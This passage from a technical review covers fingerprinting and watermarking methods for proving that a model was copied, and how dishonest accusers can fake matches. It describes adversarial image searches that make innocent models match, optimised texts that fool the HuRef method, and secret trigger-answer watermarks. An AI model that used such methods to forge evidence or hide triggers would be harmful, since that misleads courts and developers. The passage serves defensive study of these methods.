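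So far the accuser has been honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how a dishonest one can win against a model that nobody copied. The accuser trains a model and several independent ones, then searches for altered images that all of them mislabel in the same way. For a chosen wrong label y, the search lowers

L(F_A(x), y) + Σ β_F L(F(x), y), summed over the independent models F,

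where x is the altered image, F_A is the accuser's own model, L is the loss and β_F is the weight given to each independent model. An honest owner wants images that fool only the protected model and its copies. This accuser wants images that fool everyone, and can register them, with a date, before the victim has even trained a model.

The attack worked on the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues, which were designed not to match independent models. An innocent classifier with a different design and different training images gave the recorded wrong label on 94.3% of 100 images. The threshold most favourable to the accused was 87%, the lowest score among genuine copies. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, scored 68.4%, and the corresponding threshold was 36%. Finding a set of images took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, excluding the time to train the extra models.

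The accuser's own model didn't need to be good. On one dataset, an accuser whose classifier had 75% accuracy could claim ownership of one with 86.3% accuracy, when the threshold was set halfway between the typical values for copies and for independent models.

These experiments used image classifiers. The trick could be easier with language models, because a prompt can contain a disguised instruction to give the recorded answer.

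### FIT-Print's response

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to methods that compare two models' outputs without fixing in advance what those outputs should be. An accuser can then choose very easy images, which all good classifiers label correctly and confidently. In one test on dog breeds, this cut the average distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Actual copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models appeared more closely related than the copies.

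With FIT-Print, the owner chooses a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, then searches for slight changes to a set of images that make the protected model's outputs encode the pattern. In one version, each bit depends on how similar the outputs are for an image before and after the change. The owner registers the model, the images and the pattern with a trusted third party, which later reads the bits from the suspect model's outputs and counts how many differ from the pattern.

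If an independent model's bits were fair coin flips, the probability of 80 or fewer errors would be

Σ C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over d from 0 to 80,

which is just under one in a billion. That is how Shao and colleagues arrive at a threshold of 31.6% errors. FIT-Print recognised all 48 copied or derived classifiers and raised no false alarm in 144 comparisons with independent ones. Five earlier black-box methods wrongly flagged between 4.0% and 39.6% of the independent ones.

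The one-in-a-billion figure is not a reliable estimate of the real false positive rate. When the tester could see only each image's top label, independent models averaged 37% errors with one version of the method and 40% with the other, whereas fair coins would give 50%. Shao and colleagues also let a dishonest accuser include independent models in the search. This barely helped the accuser, but they acknowledge having no formal proof of resistance.

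A fixed target does not remove the risk by itself. Liu and colleagues also forced independent classifiers to give particular wrong labels, with success rates of 69% to 100% on two standard image collections. Those classifiers had only ten labels, whereas a false claim against FIT-Print must match at least 176 of 256 bits. The evidence for text is thin, because Shao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and BERT, with error rates of at most 18.8%, but report no results for independent language models.

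TRAP and TCF already fix their targets before the test. Their weak point is the accuser's freedom to choose the prompts.

### Committing in advance and testing neutrally

An owner can lock in the evidence without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can check that it produces the same code. A useful commitment would cover the protected model, the prompts, the target answers, the program that reads the answers, the number of attempts and the threshold. The owner then can't drop failed prompts or change the threshold after seeing the results. A dated commitment also gives some evidence of who had the model first.

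It does not stop the attack of Liu and colleagues, whose accuser prepares everything before making the commitment. For that reason they recommend that a judge take part in the test, in one of two ways:

- The judge runs the accuser's prompts on independent models that the accuser has never seen, and rejects the prompts if those models match too. An accuser might learn about the judge's models by filing claim after claim, so the judge should limit claims or charge for them.
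- The judge generates the prompts from the protected model. For a signature, this is necessary only once a dispute has started.

If the judge generates the prompts, the accuser can't choose them, and TCF's search is fast enough to make this practical for small language models. An accuser could still train the supposedly protected model so that an honest search finds prompts that work on many models, so the judge would also want to test the prompts on independent models.

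Liu and colleagues also want the judge to set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. Setting it at the highest score among independent models catches more thieves but makes false claims easier. Setting it at the lowest score among known copies protects the innocent, but a thief can escape by altering the copy a little more.

### Why disclosed prompts lose value

An accused company will have good reason to ask for the prompts, since its experts might find that one hints at the expected answer or that unrelated models give the same answer. But disclosing the prompts lets the company block them or train its model to respond differently, so the owner can't rely on them to find the next copy.

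Disclosure also makes any later match weaker evidence of copying. If the prompts and answers are public, an independently developed model might learn them from its training text, or someone might train a model on them to create a false match.

An owner could instead show the prompts only to a neutral examiner. Wu and colleagues suggest preserving the fixed prompts and targets, the raw responses, the letters extracted from those responses, and the list of which models count as derived or independent. A third party could then recalculate the score without querying the service again.

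FIT-Print allows part of the evidence to be public. Shao and colleagues gave an attacker the target pattern but not the altered images, and the attacker trained a copy to avoid producing the pattern. In one version of the method, the error rate rose from 4.7% to 14.9%, still well below the threshold of 31.6%.

### Comparing the weights

If a court or an auditor can obtain the suspect model's weights, prompts become much less important. A direct comparison of the numbers isn't enough, because a thief can rearrange them without changing the model's answers. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, deal with this using two tables of weights in each attention layer, W_Q and W_K, which determine how much each token attends to the others. A thief can replace them with

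P W_Q C and P W_K C⁻ᵀ,

where P reorders the rows and C is any invertible matrix. With matching changes elsewhere, the model behaves exactly as before. But in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, C cancels out:

(P W_Q C)(P W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = P (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Pᵀ.

Only the reordering is left, and it does not change the product's singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. SELF takes the 256 largest singular values from each of the first eight layers, along with a similar set of numbers from W_Qᵀ W_K, and sums the absolute differences between two models' numbers.

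Llama 2 7B was at a distance of 0.8 from its chat version and 12.7 from CodeLlama, which ProFLingo barely distinguished from unrelated models. The largest distance for a derived model was 23.3, for a version of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. The nearest unrelated model was at 34.5.

On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold of 24 partly because it scored best on that benchmark, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of the protected weights.

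Weight comparison can also help distinguish copying from distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made several small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its larger R1 model. SELF placed three of them within 5 of the models whose weights they started from. A test of the models' answers might instead find a resemblance to R1, the teacher.

SELF uses no test inputs, so an accuser has none to manipulate. A method that uses a model's weights can still be manipulated if it also relies on a test input. HuRef, an earlier method, combines the weights with a chosen text. Zhang and colleagues searched for a text that would make two unrelated models look alike, and after 100 rounds the similarity between Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B had risen from 28% to 95%.

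An operator accused of theft is unlikely to hand over the weights voluntarily, so Zhang and colleagues place weight comparison in a later stage of an investigation, after a test of the model's answers has raised suspicion. A trigger match too weak to prove copying might still justify inspecting the weights.

### Planted answers

A watermark made of a secret phrase and answer can be stronger evidence of ownership than a signature based on optimised triggers, because anyone with the weights can find another such trigger. If the owner commits to the phrase and answer before release, a copy that responds to the phrase with that answer points to a particular source and date.

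A test that relies on planted pairs can still support a false claim. Liu and colleagues attacked a watermark that teaches a classifier wrong labels for unusual images. In their attack, the accuser planted nothing and registered adversarial images instead. The innocent model gave 94.3% of the registered labels, nearly twice the strictest threshold of 48%. A judge who checks only the answers can't tell a planted response from one found by search. Long, unusual text should be harder to imitate than one of ten labels, but a judge would still need to test the pairs on other models.

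### How people identified two copied models

The best-documented recent cases relied on more ordinary evidence. In May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that processes images and text. Developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

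Both models also had the unusual ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts written on strips of bamboo, and they made the same mistakes. In SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, the Tsinghua researcher Liu Zhiyuan explains that his team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had never released the data. The shared ability and mistakes are a behavioural signature that nobody had to search for. They are much more convincing than an ordinary shared error because the training data was private, so the two models could not have learned them from the same public source.

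Matching mistakes alone could have come from training on MiniCPM's answers. Claims about the weights would address that possibility, but they are less well sourced. *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, on the aggregator site BestHub, repeats an allegation that the differences between the two sets of weights looked like small random noise, centred near zero with a standard deviation of 0.0014. According to another BestHub page, MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code after someone renamed the variables.

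The students' response settled much of the matter. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that they admitted their architecture was "very similar". They also admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). The team then withdrew the model.

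An admission by Mistral's chief executive also identified "miqu", the leaked model mentioned earlier. Xu and colleagues note that it was leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. A trigger test could have shown that the file matched Mistral's model, but not that the customer had received the model legitimately and the public had not, or what rights Mistral had in weights derived from Meta's Llama 2.
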